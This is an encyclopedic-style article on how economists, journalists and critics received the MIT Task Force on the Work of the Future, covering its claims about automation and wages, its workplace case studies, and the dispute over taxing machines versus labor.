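# Reception and criticism of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future

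## What the task force reported and recommended

From 2018 to 2020, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, a group of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies were affecting jobs, mainly in the United States. They concluded that change would come slowly and that machines would not soon put most people out of work. In their view, the real problem was that most American workers had gained little from four decades of rising productivity (output per hour of work). Journalists, economists, labor advocates and technologists have argued over those conclusions since, more so after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

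### Origin, members and publications

L. Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, commissioned the task force in the spring of 2018, when predictions of mass unemployment were common. *The Work of the Future* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020), the task force's final report, recalls a widely cited study that estimated robots or AI could do nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries, and a New Yorker cover that showed robots walking to work past a human beggar. Reif wrote in a magazine column, *The work of the future* (2019), that when he asked people what was coming he found "many strong opinions but relatively little research." MIT's provost, Schmidt, announced the project to the university on 27 February 2018 in a letter, *MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future* (Schmidt, 2018).

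David Autor, a labor economist, and David Mindell, an engineer and historian who also ran a technology company, co-chaired the task force. Elisabeth Reynolds, head of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, was executive director. More than 20 professors from 12 departments took part, along with over 20 graduate students. The professors included the roboticists Daniela Rus and Julie Shah, the political scientist Suzanne Berger and the anthropologist Christine Walley.

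MIT News reported in October 2018 that the task force had assembled two outside boards. By 2020 the advisory board had 22 members. More than half were current or former business executives, including Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Ginni Rometty of IBM and Jeff Wilke of Amazon. Two members were union leaders: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and David Rolf of the service workers' union SEIU. Scholars and technologists, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks, made up most of the research board.

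At the launch, MIT News said the task force would publish periodic findings, final reports and a book for general readers. The interim report came out in September 2019. Autor and colleagues published the final report on 17 November 2020. It lists 20 research briefs, short papers on single subjects that members and invited scholars wrote under their own names. MIT Press published the book in January 2022 and a paperback in October 2023.

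### Automation, augmentation and polarization

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before. It is defined by task rather than by job. Software that reads X-rays, for example, takes over only one of a radiologist's tasks, which also include examining patients and planning treatment. Augmentation is the use of machines or software to make workers better at tasks they still do, as when design software lets an architect try out more plans in a day.

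In its interim report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) distinguished between substitution, in which technology takes over workers' tasks, and complementarity, in which it makes workers more productive. The same tool often has both effects. Design software, for example, made architects more productive and took work away from the draftspersons who used to draw for them. The task force complained that popular discussion covered only substitution.

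Polarization is the growth of high-paid and low-paid occupations while middle-paid ones shrink. The task force's explanation starts with computers, which took over much of the work in bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly because it follows rules that a programmer can write down. Most of that work was middle-paid. Cleaning, cooking and home care require dexterity and face-to-face contact, which machines still handled badly, so low-paid jobs of this sort grew in number. Computers also gave professionals easier access to information, which made them more productive. According to the interim report, middle-skill occupations made up 38% of American employment in 1970 and 23% in 2016, though trade with China also contributed to the fall.

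### The four claims

Autor and colleagues number six conclusions. The last three are all remedies, so the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Technology replaces some work and creates other work. It is not eliminating work altogether, and for about twenty years rich countries will be short of workers, not of jobs.
2. The effects of AI and robotics are momentous but unfold gradually, often over decades.
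3. Rising productivity did not bring broad increases in income because American labor market institutions and policies fell into disrepair.
4. The remedy is to improve the quality of jobs, cultivate workers' skills and invest in innovation.

The main figure behind claim 1 is that 63% of American jobs in 2018 had not been "invented" in 1940. Autor and two other economists, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, went through the manuals that the US Census Bureau uses to classify occupations and noted which titles were new in each decade. The 63% is the share of 2018 employment in titles added after 1940. Wind turbine technician, added in 2010, is plainly new work, but beautician, added in 1950, is less convincing because people did that job for pay long before the manual listed it. The figure also doesn't account for jobs that disappeared.

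Autor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to why automation would not reduce total employment, but they describe forces that offset job losses. Tools such as a roofer's nail gun make workers more productive. Higher productivity raises incomes, and people spend the money on bigger houses, travel and healthcare, all of which take workers to supply. New industries also create tasks that nobody did before. As evidence that these forces have outweighed job losses so far, they cite the rising share of American adults in paid work over the twentieth century. Their chart shows that women account for the rise. Between 1890 and 2015, the employed share of women rose from 18% to 57%, while that of men fell from 84% to 69%. The chart is therefore good evidence against a general collapse of work, but it mixes the effects of technology with a huge social change. They write that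 "no economic law dictates" that new work must match the old, though historically the two have tended to evolve together.

The task force based its forecast of more openings than workers on demography. In its interim report, it noted that the American labor force grew by 1.2% a year between 1996 and 2006 but by only 0.5% a year in the following decade, as birth rates fell and immigration rules tightened. Official projections showed factory production jobs falling by 406,000 between 2016 and 2026, but nearly two million production workers would reach retirement age in the same years, so firms would still need to hire about 1.5 million. The task force expected the United States to face an aging population and scarce labor, as Japan already did. The argument works only if machines displace workers more slowly than workers retire.

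Claim 2, which is important to the rest, is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use across firms. Autor and colleagues found that the largest effects on work were still coming from the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, not from AI or robots. In a 2019 industry survey that they cite, 80% of respondents used software to manage their warehouses and 15% used autonomous mobile robots. The survey measured adoption at that time, so it can't be used to predict how fast a different kind of technology would spread. Much of the other evidence came from field studies of factories, insurers and hospitals, and the task force's forecasts for driverless vehicles follow the same reasoning. The task force also concluded that slow change leaves time to write policies and train people, so there is less time for claim 4 if claim 2 is wrong.

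Autor and colleagues give the most statistics for claim 3. From 1948 to 1978, American output per hour rose by 108% and the average pay of production and nonsupervisory workers by 95%. From 1978 to 2016, productivity rose by another 66%, but the median worker's pay rose by 9%. Among men without a four-year college degree, average weekly earnings after inflation peaked around 1980 and were 10% to 20% lower in 2017. Men with college or postgraduate degrees gained 25% to 50% over the same period. These earnings figures are group averages and don't track individual men. Autor and colleagues concede that price indexes probably understate the rise in living standards, but they deny that this changes the pattern.

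Blaming institutions takes a further step, which is to compare countries. Germany, Sweden and Canada had the same computers and faced the same global competition, the argument goes, and their workers did better. Among 24 countries between 1995 and 2013, the gap between productivity growth and median wage growth was 1.3 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.2 in Germany, Austria and Norway. The authors then list what set America apart:

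- Collective bargaining agreements covered 26% of workers in 1979 and 12% in 2017.
- Congress let inflation eat away the federal minimum wage, which by 2020 was worth about 35% less than in 1979.
- Labor law did not keep up with the growth of contract, temporary and gig work.
- The government opened trade with Mexico and China without doing enough for the people who lost jobs to it.

Because wages fell behind productivity to some degree in many countries, the authors infer that technology, and not only institutions, is "likely part of the explanation." They do not consider the falling labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, the main cause. By their account, it fell mainly after 2000, two decades after median pay began to lag productivity. The comparison with other countries is good evidence that stagnation was avoidable, but weaker evidence about which of the four American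 failings caused it.

The pay of low-skill workers is key evidence for claim 4. In 2015 they earned $10.33 an hour in the United States, $14.01 in Canada, $18.18 in Germany and $24.28 in Denmark, adjusted for purchasing power. These figures are before tax, but they also leave out benefits such as the six weeks of paid vacation that a McDonald's worker gets in Denmark. Autor and colleagues use them to argue that polarization would not be a problem on its own if low-paid jobs offered a decent living. They also cite a randomized trial to support the part of the claim about skills. It tested Project QUEST, a San Antonio program that trains low-wage workers for jobs local firms expect to fill, and by the ninth year participants were earning over $5,000 a year more than the control group. For the part about innovation, they point out that federal research money helped create the internet, semiconductors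 and AI, and that new industries followed.

### The recommendations

The last chapter of the final report addresses the next presidential administration. Its main proposals are these:

| Subject | The problem in the authors' account | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Real value about 35% below its 1979 level | Raise the federal minimum to at least 40% of the national median wage and index it to inflation; let localities go higher |
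| Unemployment insurance | Under 30% of the unemployed have received benefits since 2011 | Count a worker's most recent earnings; base eligibility on hours, not earnings; cover people seeking part-time work of 20 hours or more; pay more to those who lose part of their hours |
| Collective bargaining | 12% of workers covered in 2017 | Strengthen and enforce the law on union access; permit new forms of representation; protect organizing by domestic, home-care and farm workers and by independent contractors |
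| Training | Main federal workforce funding fell from $4.62 billion in 2001 to $2.82 billion in 2019 | Fund community colleges and job-training intermediaries competitively; encourage employers to train low-wage staff; raise college completion rates; evaluate programs rigorously |
| Research | Public share of research and development spending fell from about 40% in 1985 to 25% in 2015 | Raise federal spending and direct it to areas that private firms neglect, including human-centered AI and collaborative robots |
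| Taxes on machines and labor | The tax code favors buying machinery over investing in workers | End accelerated depreciation; tax all corporations equally; keep the research tax credit and add one for employer training |

Basing unemployment insurance on hours matters because under an earnings test, low-paid workers must work more hours than well-paid ones to qualify. In early 2019, someone who had worked 20 hours a week for half a year at the minimum wage would not have qualified in five states, including Arizona and Ohio. New forms of representation include works councils, which are elected bodies that represent a firm's employees in countries such as Germany. American law bars them at nonunion businesses.

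Accelerated depreciation lets a firm deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable income faster than the machine wears out, an advantage that doesn't apply to wages. The authors argue that firms therefore automate some tasks they would otherwise leave to people, an argument that Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo made in one of the research briefs.

Autor and colleagues call employer-based health insurance "dysfunctional" and want it modernized, but they leave it out of their recommendations because they consider it beyond their mandate. They also leave out guaranteed income because they judge the evidence too preliminary.

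### From the interim report to the book

The task force's diagnosis changed little between the 2019 interim report and the 2020 final report. Its forecast about job openings appears in both in almost the same words, although only the interim report gives the demographic case for it at length. The policy proposals changed much more. In 2019 the task force named broad directions, such as giving workers more say in corporate decisions, and admitted it was unsure what the rules should be. It proposed a level for the minimum wage and changes to unemployment insurance only in the final report.

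The idea of "so-so technologies" was less prominent in the final report than in the interim report, which had a section on it. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity little. Self-checkout machines are the standard example, because the customer does the cashier's job less well. The main text of the final report repeats the concern about excessive automation but doesn't use the term.

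The supporting examples also changed. In 2019 the task force listed Korea among the countries that shared productivity gains far more equally than the United States. A year later, in the 24-country comparison, Korea and Poland were the only countries with a wider gap between productivity and median wages than the United States.

The interim report appeared during the tightest American labor market in decades, but by the time the final report came out, the pandemic had put millions out of work. Autor and colleagues wrote that technology had little to do with that crisis, and they kept their long-run conclusions. The book, which went on sale ten months before ChatGPT was released, is the MIT Press version of the final report, so objections to the 2020 argument mostly apply to it as well.

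## How the press and reviewers received its evidence

Steve Lohr covered the final report for The New York Times in November 2020. His article, *Don't Fear the Robots, and Other Lessons From a Study*, called the task force's conclusions "wide-ranging" and set out four findings. Although the headline was about robots, the first finding was that most American workers had fared poorly. Lohr wrote that everyone knew average wages had stagnated, but that the MIT analysis went further, for example by showing that pay had fallen for men without four-year degrees. The second finding was a forecast that there would be more job openings than workers.

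Axios' *The robo-job apocalypse is being delayed* put the reassurance first in the text as well. It mentioned low-quality jobs near the top but left the pay figures for a later passage labeled "Yes, but." The headline also changed the claim by implying that the apocalypse was still coming, when the task force had found no compelling evidence of a jobless future. Elisabeth Reynolds may have encouraged this reading by telling an audience that week that adoption was at the start of a 30-to-40-year cycle. Axios also wrote that 63% of jobs in 2018 "didn't even exist in 1940," a loose description of a figure based on a count of new job titles.

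Much of the other coverage had the same slant. The Boston public radio station WBUR covered the interim report in *Robots Won't Take Away All Our Jobs, MIT Report Finds* (2019), though the story went on to describe inequality as the larger concern. The introduction to *Hitting the Books*, the technology site Engadget's extract from the book, joked that robots were taking our jobs but at least doing it slowly. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, was an exception. It put inequality in its headline, *Work of the Future Task Force report calls attention to exacerbated inequality* (2019), and mentioned the exaggerated "job apocalypse" in the line below.

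Autor and colleagues had given pay at least as much weight as job loss. They wrote that their research did not confirm the vision of robots pushing people out of work but did uncover something "equally pernicious," a labor market in which most workers got only a tiny part of the gains from rising productivity. Journalists did have a basis for putting jobs first, since the first of the report's six numbered conclusions is that technology is not eliminating work. But their headlines gave a forecast that nobody could yet check more prominence than forty years of pay records.

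### The insurance company

Estimates such as "nearly half of all jobs could be automated" describe what might be technically possible. Task force members visited workplaces to see what firms were doing, and this fieldwork is the main reason to call their account of technology well grounded.

Reynolds, Brown and Ryan (2021), in *Digital Transformation in a White Collar Firm*, studied one multinational insurer with about 70,000 employees, holding about 25 interviews between spring 2019 and summer 2020. The company had tried robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to carry out routine steps on a computer. The software replaced more than 60 workers in 2018 but saved far less than consultants had promised. Employees who supposedly did the same job did it in different ways, so one set of rules didn't fit them all. A manager said the firm had expected to automate processes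 one to nine but could automate only two to four.

Reynolds and colleagues note that robotic process automation arguably isn't AI, so the insurer's disappointment was not really a failure of machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules. The case is good evidence that office work is less uniform than it looks, but we can learn little from it about software that can cope with variety.

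Machine learning did work at the insurer on a narrower problem. The firm spends about $1.1 billion a year on outside lawyers, and 20 to 30 auditors check the bills for charges it shouldn't pay. The developers started by asking only whether photocopying was an allowed expense. Guidelines differed by state, and staff recorded the same charge as "photocopying," "duplicating" or "Xeroxing." The developers then found that the auditors had eight different ways of deciding, and spent eight months working out a common standard with them. That exercise saved money in itself.

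Another problem was that the model received its data only after the firm had paid the bills, so the team had to rearrange the process. The model's accuracy eventually rose from 13% to 85%. Between 40% and 50% of the auditors had said the idea would never work. The team won them over by running the model on bills the auditors had already checked, so anything it caught was something they had missed. Within six months, the model had saved an extra $1 million.

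Autor and colleagues write in the overview of their technology chapter that this tool also required the firm to hire more auditors. But when they describe the case a few pages later, they don't mention any such hiring. They say that auditors moved on to more complex work and that, across the firm, hiring slowed in the departments that used AI.

Software also helped sales staff by pulling in records of a customer's cars, accidents and credit, which cut sign-up time from about an hour to half an hour. Ten years earlier the insurer had expected in-person agents to gradually disappear, but their number held roughly steady because many customers still wanted to talk to a person before buying.

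The effect on employment was harsher than these examples suggest. At the internal help desk, chatbots handled simple requests such as password resets for $1.50 or less, compared with about $20 for a phone call. Staffing stayed flat while requests grew by 15% to 20%. Nobody lost a job to the chatbots, but the firm did not hire people it might otherwise have hired. A much larger cut came from a new way of organizing software teams, which put 2,134 employees, mostly analysts and project managers, at risk between 2016 and 2018. About 39% of them left the firm, and the firm dismissed 70% of those who left. This fits the task force's view that AI was not yet the main force changing work.

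### The distribution centers

Frank Levy, an emeritus professor at MIT, and Arshia Mehta, a student at Wellesley College, studied the warehouses that send goods to shops and homes. They interviewed automation suppliers, warehouse managers and company leaders, and found that firms were adopting robots gradually. The adoption figures that Autor and colleagues set beside these interviews come from trade surveys, not from the task force. One was a poll that the trade magazine Logistics Management took of its own readers and published as "There's No Stopping Warehouse Automation." A third of respondents used automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around a building, and fewer than a fifth used automated picking or packaging. The percentages are rough because the respondents weren't a random sample of warehouses. The interviews also suggested that automation was limited, since commercially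 available robots could not take the plastic wrapping off a pallet of goods.

Since 2000, employment in warehousing and storage had more than doubled to 1.1 million, because online shopping created more work than machines took away. Mehta and Levy (2020), in *Warehousing, Trucking, and Technology*, wrote that in eight to ten years automation would probably be strong enough to reduce the total number of jobs in warehousing and trucking. This is compatible with the task force's forecast for the whole economy, but much less reassuring for warehouse workers. The trade press stressed that change would be gradual, and Supply Chain Xchange's *Technology is changing the logistics workforce* predicted "small steps rather than grand leaps."

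A year earlier, Gutelius and Theodore (2019) had reached a similar view of job numbers in *The Future of Warehouse Work*, a report for the UC Berkeley Labor Center. They expected no dramatic losses, but they thought technology would make warehouse work less skilled, faster and more closely watched. Their report came out before the task force's warehouse research and was not a response to it, but the two projects were not entirely separate, because the report's acknowledgments thank Levy for his guidance and support. Autor and colleagues also raise the danger of surveillance, but mainly as a question about how firms should design such systems.

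Case studies like these are useful for explaining why adoption is slow. A survey could have recorded that the insurer used machine learning on legal bills, but not that the auditors disagreed about the rules or that the data arrived too late. Case studies can't show what later technology will be capable of, because the people interviewed in 2019 and 2020 were describing the tools they had. One of the insurer's AI staff thought that general AI, able to handle any kind of problem, was decades or even centuries away, but that opinion isn't evidence of when it will arrive.

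Some of the obstacles the researchers found would shrink if the technology improved. A robot hand that could grasp any object would remove the main reason for employing human pickers, and software that could interpret inconsistent records would reduce the need to standardize them first. Other obstacles would remain, such as cautious managers, skeptical staff and the expense of refitting an old warehouse. The fieldwork shows that both kinds of obstacle existed, but not how long adoption would take once the first kind was gone. Because each study covers firms that are still in business, it misses jobs lost at competitors.

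### Miller and Davenport's 30 cases

Steven Miller and Thomas Davenport made the closest outside check on this evidence. They had just completed 30 case studies of people working with AI systems, 24 in North America and six in Southeast Asia, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Work* they compared what they had seen with the final report's conclusions.

They agreed entirely that machines seldom replaced workers and that change was slow. Almost all the organizations said that AI and robots had freed people for more complex tasks, without significant job losses. Most of the systems had taken years to build and put to use. The life insurer MassMutual and the grocery chain Kroger had each bought a company for its digital expertise, and both still needed several years to absorb it.

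To explain the delay, Miller and Davenport borrowed the productivity J-curve of Erik Brynjolfsson, Seth Benzell and Daniel Rock from one of the task force's own research briefs. A firm that adopts a powerful new technology must spend money and effort on new procedures, skills and ways of organizing work. That spending produces little at first, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Miller and Davenport allowed that a firm could benefit quickly from ready-made software that it didn't need to connect closely to its other systems, but they expected the benefits to be smaller because of that limited connection.

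Miller and Davenport differed with the task force over training. Autor and colleagues had concluded that workers need "excellent skills programs" in schools, colleges and adult training. In Miller and Davenport's 30 cases, most workers had learned their new skills on the job or had been motivated enough to learn on their own. The pair also thought the final report gave too little emphasis to people who combine business and technical knowledge, whom many of the companies they studied needed.

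Autor and colleagues disagreed with Miller and Davenport less than it seems, because they were recommending what training workers should have, while Miller and Davenport were describing what workers got. The insurer that the task force studied fits Miller and Davenport's description. Its agents learned to use new apps and tablets on the job. Among the at-risk employees who stayed with the firm, 51% applied for other positions there without formal retraining, and only 10% completed its three-month coding course. The course seems to have worked for those who finished, since 86% of the at-risk graduates moved into programming-related jobs, but they had applied and been selected for it. Informal learning could mean that workers manage without programs or that they badly need better ones. Miller and Davenport leaned toward the second view, warning that most employees were largely on their own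 and that learning this way was easier for people with degrees.

The agreement on jobs and pace is weaker evidence than it appears from the number of cases. Both groups studied firms in roughly the same period, so both would have missed anything that later technology made possible. Miller and Davenport also acknowledged that all of their cases were successful deployments. They visited after a system was running and producing gains, when any workers it had displaced were already gone, and the people they interviewed were mostly enthusiastic. Many of the companies were also growing, which makes it easier to keep staff.

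The same selection weakens the evidence for slow adoption less than the evidence for low job losses. If even the successful projects took years, a sample that included stalled and abandoned ones would probably not show faster adoption. The 30 cases provide no evidence on wages or polarization. Miller and Davenport repeated the task force's warning about unequal gains but said their research had not addressed the subject.

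Miller and Davenport also had some professional ties to the task force. MIT Press was about to publish both their book and the task force's, and Davenport had written with George Westerman, whom the task force lists as a contributor. Such ties are common among people who study the same subject, and they matter much less than the choice of cases.

### Reviews and endorsements of the book

The short notices of the 2022 book were favorable but did little to test its evidence. The Foreign Affairs notice, reproduced in *Book Published* (2022), an announcement from MIT's program in science, technology and society, mostly summarizes the book. It attributes America's wider gap between pay and productivity to "policy, not technology." This claim is stronger than the authors' own, since they had conceded that technology was probably part of the explanation.

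CHOICE, a magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, called the book by Autor and colleagues an "excellent, easy-to-read summary" of how technology had affected labor markets. The reviewer added that most of it continued the discussion in earlier task force publications, making it "familiar ground for those acquainted with the project," but still recommended it for most libraries. Other assessments appeared in The Independent Review, published by the Independent Institute, and, in 2024, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review.

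Some apparently independent praise came from people connected with the project. The MIT announcement includes endorsements from Indra Nooyi, Eric Schmidt, Ginni Rometty, Annette Parker and the union leader David Rolf. All five sat on the task force's advisory board, but the announcement identifies them only by their other positions. Robert Solow, the Nobel laureate who wrote the book's foreword, was also on the board. Lohr did disclose Parker's role as an adviser when he quoted her on training in The New York Times.

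Some of the coverage came from MIT itself. The World Economic Forum (2019) published an article on the interim report using text from MIT News, the university's news office, so a reader who found both might have taken them for independent accounts. After the final report, MIT Sloan, the university's business school, published its faculty's appreciation of the work. Two of the school's professors, Thomas Kochan and Paul Osterman, were members of the task force, which had also drawn on their research.

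## Disputes over wages, automation taxes and policy

The most detailed criticism of the task force's policy ideas concerned heavier taxes on machines. The idea came from a 2020 research brief by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argued that the American tax code encourages firms to replace workers even when the machines are hardly more productive. The task force had made a similar point in its interim report and adopted a version of the proposal in its final report, so some objections to the brief also apply to the task force.

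### The worked example

In an October 2020 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Acemoglu explained the brief's main figures. For a worker to take home $100, an employer has to spend $125, an effective tax of 25% that has barely changed since the 1980s. Over the same period, the tax on equipment and software fell from about 15% to about 5%. The biggest of the reasons he gave for the fall was more generous depreciation allowances.

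Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 before tax, and a machine that does the same job costs 110. With a tax of 25 percent on the worker and 5 percent on the machine, the worker costs 125 and the machine 115.5, so the firm buys the machine. The firm saves 9.5, but the economy uses resources worth 10 more than it needed to.

| Case | Worker's cost to the firm | Machine's cost to the firm | The firm picks |
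|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 100 | 110 | Worker |
| 25% on labor, 5% on machines | 125 | 115.5 | Machine |
| 25% on labor, 15% on machines (1990s) | 125 | 126.5 | Worker |
| Labor tax comes entirely out of wages, 5% on machines | 100 | 115.5 | Worker |

The example is simplified, because taxes on capital apply to the income a machine earns, not to its price. But it shows how so-so technology can be profitable.

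In Acemoglu's own example, ten workers cost $95,000 each and the software that could replace them costs $1 million a year. Before tax, the workers are $50,000 cheaper. After tax, they cost about $1.19 million and the software costs $1.05 million. He recommended returning to the tax structure of the 1990s, but at that period's 15% rate the software would cost $1.15 million and the firm would still automate. At today's rates, a machine can cost up to 19% more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax. At the 1990s rates the margin is about 9%, so his reform would prevent only some of the automation he objects to. He also wanted lower payroll taxes, but thought them unlikely at a time of large deficits.

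The brief's estimate of the benefits came from a longer technical paper, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). In it, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best possible taxes, with automation at its most efficient level, would raise employment by 5.85% and the labor share by 0.53 percentage points. In a revised version, they put the gains at 4.02% and 0.78 points. Because the employment estimate fell by almost a third between drafts, it is best read as rough. They also calculated in the revised paper that more modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%.

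BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* gave the standard economic argument for taxing capital lightly, which is that investors cut back sharply when taxes rise, leaving the economy less productive. According to Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, however, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that capital and labor both respond only modestly to taxes, and inferred that the two should be taxed at similar rates.

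The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, used a different model and got the opposite result. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson reported that permanently extending faster write-offs for equipment and keeping immediate deductions for research would raise output by 1.1% and create 230,000 jobs.

### Atkinson's objections

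Robert Atkinson, founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), answered the brief in 18 numbered points. In ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), he argued that payroll taxes don't raise the cost of labor, because employers recover them by paying lower wages. Workers pay their own income tax, so it doesn't raise the employer's cost either. If he is right, the worker in the example takes home 80 and costs the firm 100, less than the machine at 115.5, so the tax bias toward automation disappears. The argument is weakest for the lowest-paid workers, since an employer can't cut pay below the minimum wage to recover a tax.

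But the gap between what the firm pays and what the worker receives still matters for cheaper machines. A firm might buy a machine for 90, or 94.5 with tax, to replace a worker who cost it 100 but would have done the job for 80. The firm was right to buy it if she soon finds another job where her work is worth 100. If she stays out of work, the machine costs the economy 90 to do what she would have done for 80.

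The disagreement is largely about what happens to displaced workers. Atkinson expected "a short period of unemployment" and then a new job producing something else. In its final report, however, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2020) cited an evaluation of federal retraining programs in which close to 75% of participants found jobs, but at 75% to 85% of their old earnings. Those figures don't show how the same people would have done without retraining, but they suggest that losing a job can lower a worker's income for a long time.

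Atkinson also accused the brief of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. The passage he quoted doesn't support the charge. It describes two opposing effects of machines: they take over tasks, which reduces demand for labor, and they raise productivity, which leads the firm to expand and hire. Watson quoted the next sentence, which Atkinson left out and which states that jobs and earnings will tend to rise if the productivity effect is stronger. Atkinson's stronger point was that cheaper goods leave consumers with more money to spend elsewhere, which creates jobs at other firms, though whether this is enough to offset the losses is an empirical question.

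Both critics cited a study of industrial robots in 17 countries. Watson reported that between 1993 and 2007 robots raised productivity and wages without affecting total hours worked, though some evidence suggested they harmed low-skilled workers. This is a good reason to doubt that automation in general reduces employment, but it is weaker evidence against the brief, which concerned machines that firms would not buy without the tax advantage.

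Atkinson also argued that the tax code should favor investment in machinery because it benefits other firms and society. In the example, the machine costs 10 more than the worker, so benefits to others worth more than 10 would justify it, but he gave no figure for those benefits. A new machine tool might well teach suppliers and competitors something, but a grocery store's self-checkout seems less likely to teach its neighbors anything.

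He did argue well that self-checkout can save time even if shoppers scan more slowly than cashiers, as long as it shortens the wait in line by more than it lengthens the scanning. From cases like this he concluded that "all automation is good automation," since a company that kept buying useless machines would lose business to its competitors. That doesn't follow if taxes distort the choice. In the worked example, the firm that buys the wasteful machine has lower costs than the one that keeps the worker, so competition favors the firm that made the worse choice.

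### The labor share and immediate deductions

The brief cited the fall in the labor share, from 63.6% in 1980 to 56.6% in 2017, as a sign of automation's effects. Atkinson replied that higher self-employment income, which is also pay for work, offset virtually all of the decline, and higher rental income offset even more. He quoted Jason Furman and Peter Orszag, two former Obama administration officials, who had written that the share going to productive capital was largely stable and that the difference had gone to housing. If so, the money went to landlords and homeowners rather than the owners of robots, and the falling labor share is poor evidence of excessive automation.

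Watson and Atkinson both argued that letting firms deduct equipment immediately is not a special favor, because firms already deduct wages immediately. If the corporate tax rate is 20% and a machine costs 100, deducting the full price at once saves the firm 20, and the government later takes 20% of what the machine earns. The government has in effect paid a fifth of the cost for a fifth of the return, so a machine that only just pays for itself bears no net tax. Corporate tax then treats equipment and wages alike. However, workers still owe income and payroll tax on their wages, and there is no equivalent tax on the machine, although its owners may pay tax on their dividends.

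Watson added that other economists had found a much smaller gap than the one between Acemoglu's tax rates of 25% for labor and 5% for equipment and software. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that labor was taxed only slightly more than capital in 2018. Their estimates cover capital in general, not just equipment and software, so both sets of figures could be right.

Acemoglu and Atkinson debated the brief at an ITIF event in November 2020. ITIF's *Is the United States Tax System Favoring Excessive Automation?* summarizes their opening positions but does not include Acemoglu's replies to specific objections.

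### What applies to the task force itself

Atkinson blames the whole project in his title, but his 18 points are about the brief, and several don't apply to the task force's own reports. Autor and colleagues had not treated the labor share as the main cause of stagnant pay. They also had not proposed a tax on particular kinds of automation, an idea Atkinson ridiculed by imagining a company and the tax authorities arguing over whether a machine had replaced anyone. Their final report proposed ending accelerated depreciation for machinery generally. This would avoid disputes over which machines replace workers, but it would also make machines that help workers more expensive.

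In a January 2021 GovAI webinar, *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, Autor called the idea "quite controversial" and credited it to Acemoglu's group. He said capital investment was good in general but could be counterproductive at the margin.

Atkinson criticized the task force directly in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank. He was responding to the 2019 interim report, since he quotes from its introduction and its section on fiscal policy. He exaggerated when he complained that the task force supported only technology that gives workers better tools. In the interim report, Autor and colleagues asked for more federal investment in AI and robotics to promote economic growth, though they did want to "nudge innovation" toward technology that complements workers.

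The two sides measured the tax treatment of training differently. Atkinson noted that firms can deduct the cost of training in the year they pay for it, while for much of the time they have had to spread deductions for machinery over several years, which favors investment in people. The task force counted the income tax that workers pay on earnings from their skills, and on that basis the tax code favors machines.

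Atkinson's program was closer to the task force's than his tone suggests. In the same essay, he supported a higher minimum wage, higher top income tax rates and a "world-class" training system. In ITIF's *Automation Is Not to Blame for the Growth of Income Inequality* (2021), he also wanted to help unions organize and to make every employer provide health insurance and paid leave. But he would not accept slower automation in exchange for any of these policies.

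### The Independent Review's assessment

The reviewer for The Independent Review, the journal of the Independent Institute, praised the first half of the book, calling it an "excellent introduction" to labor market trends, and treated the evidence against mass displacement as the book's main contribution. The reviewer was more critical of the second half, describing the policy agenda as ambitious "but poorly supported by the Task Force's work." The reviewer found no new evidence even on the decline of unions, which claim 3 depends on.

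The reviewer also thought that the policies worked against each other. The book recommends subsidies for investment so that firms adopt new technology, but also higher taxes on capital so that firms use more labor. It supports higher minimum wages, wider collective bargaining and more generous unemployment benefits, all of which can make workers more expensive, giving firms another reason to automate. If cheap capital reduces the demand for labor, as the book argues, expensive labor should do so as well. The reviewer allowed that the policies might be compatible, but said the book lacks an economic framework to show how.

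The final report recommends directing research money toward human-centered AI and collaborative robots while ending a tax break that covers machinery of every kind. These policies are consistent if the government can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. That is hard to predict, because even a single company can use software in both ways. One insurer in the task force's fieldwork used it to help its sales staff and to avoid hiring at its help desk.

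Ioana Marinescu, a University of Pennsylvania economist outside the task force who was a discussant at the GovAI webinar, explained that many employers have enough power to pay workers less than they are worth to the firm. For example, a firm with ten workers at $10 an hour might have to offer $11 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the extra worker costs it $21 an hour, made up of $11 for the new worker and a $1 raise for each of the other ten. Under a $12 minimum wage, the firm has to pay its existing staff $12 anyway, so the eleventh worker costs only $12 and hiring becomes more attractive. Marinescu said her own research had found this pattern across American states, with higher minimum wages tending to increase employment where employers faced less competition for workers.

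This works only up to a point, because a high enough minimum wage would still make machines the better choice. The authors also seem to accept that firms will adapt. According to the Foreign Affairs notice that MIT STS reproduced, they argue that a higher minimum wage would spur employers to make low-paid workers more productive. Some employers would do this by training people and others by buying equipment, and the reviewer's question about how to encourage one without the other is still fair.

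### Labor and employer power

David Rolf, a union leader from SEIU, called the task force's report "an important signal, coming from MIT." He later endorsed the book as an "antidote to much of today's economic orthodoxy." Rolf sat on the advisory board, so his praise didn't come from an outsider. His approval is easy to understand, because unions had long blamed stagnant pay on weak bargaining power, and a university famous for engineering now agreed with much of that argument.

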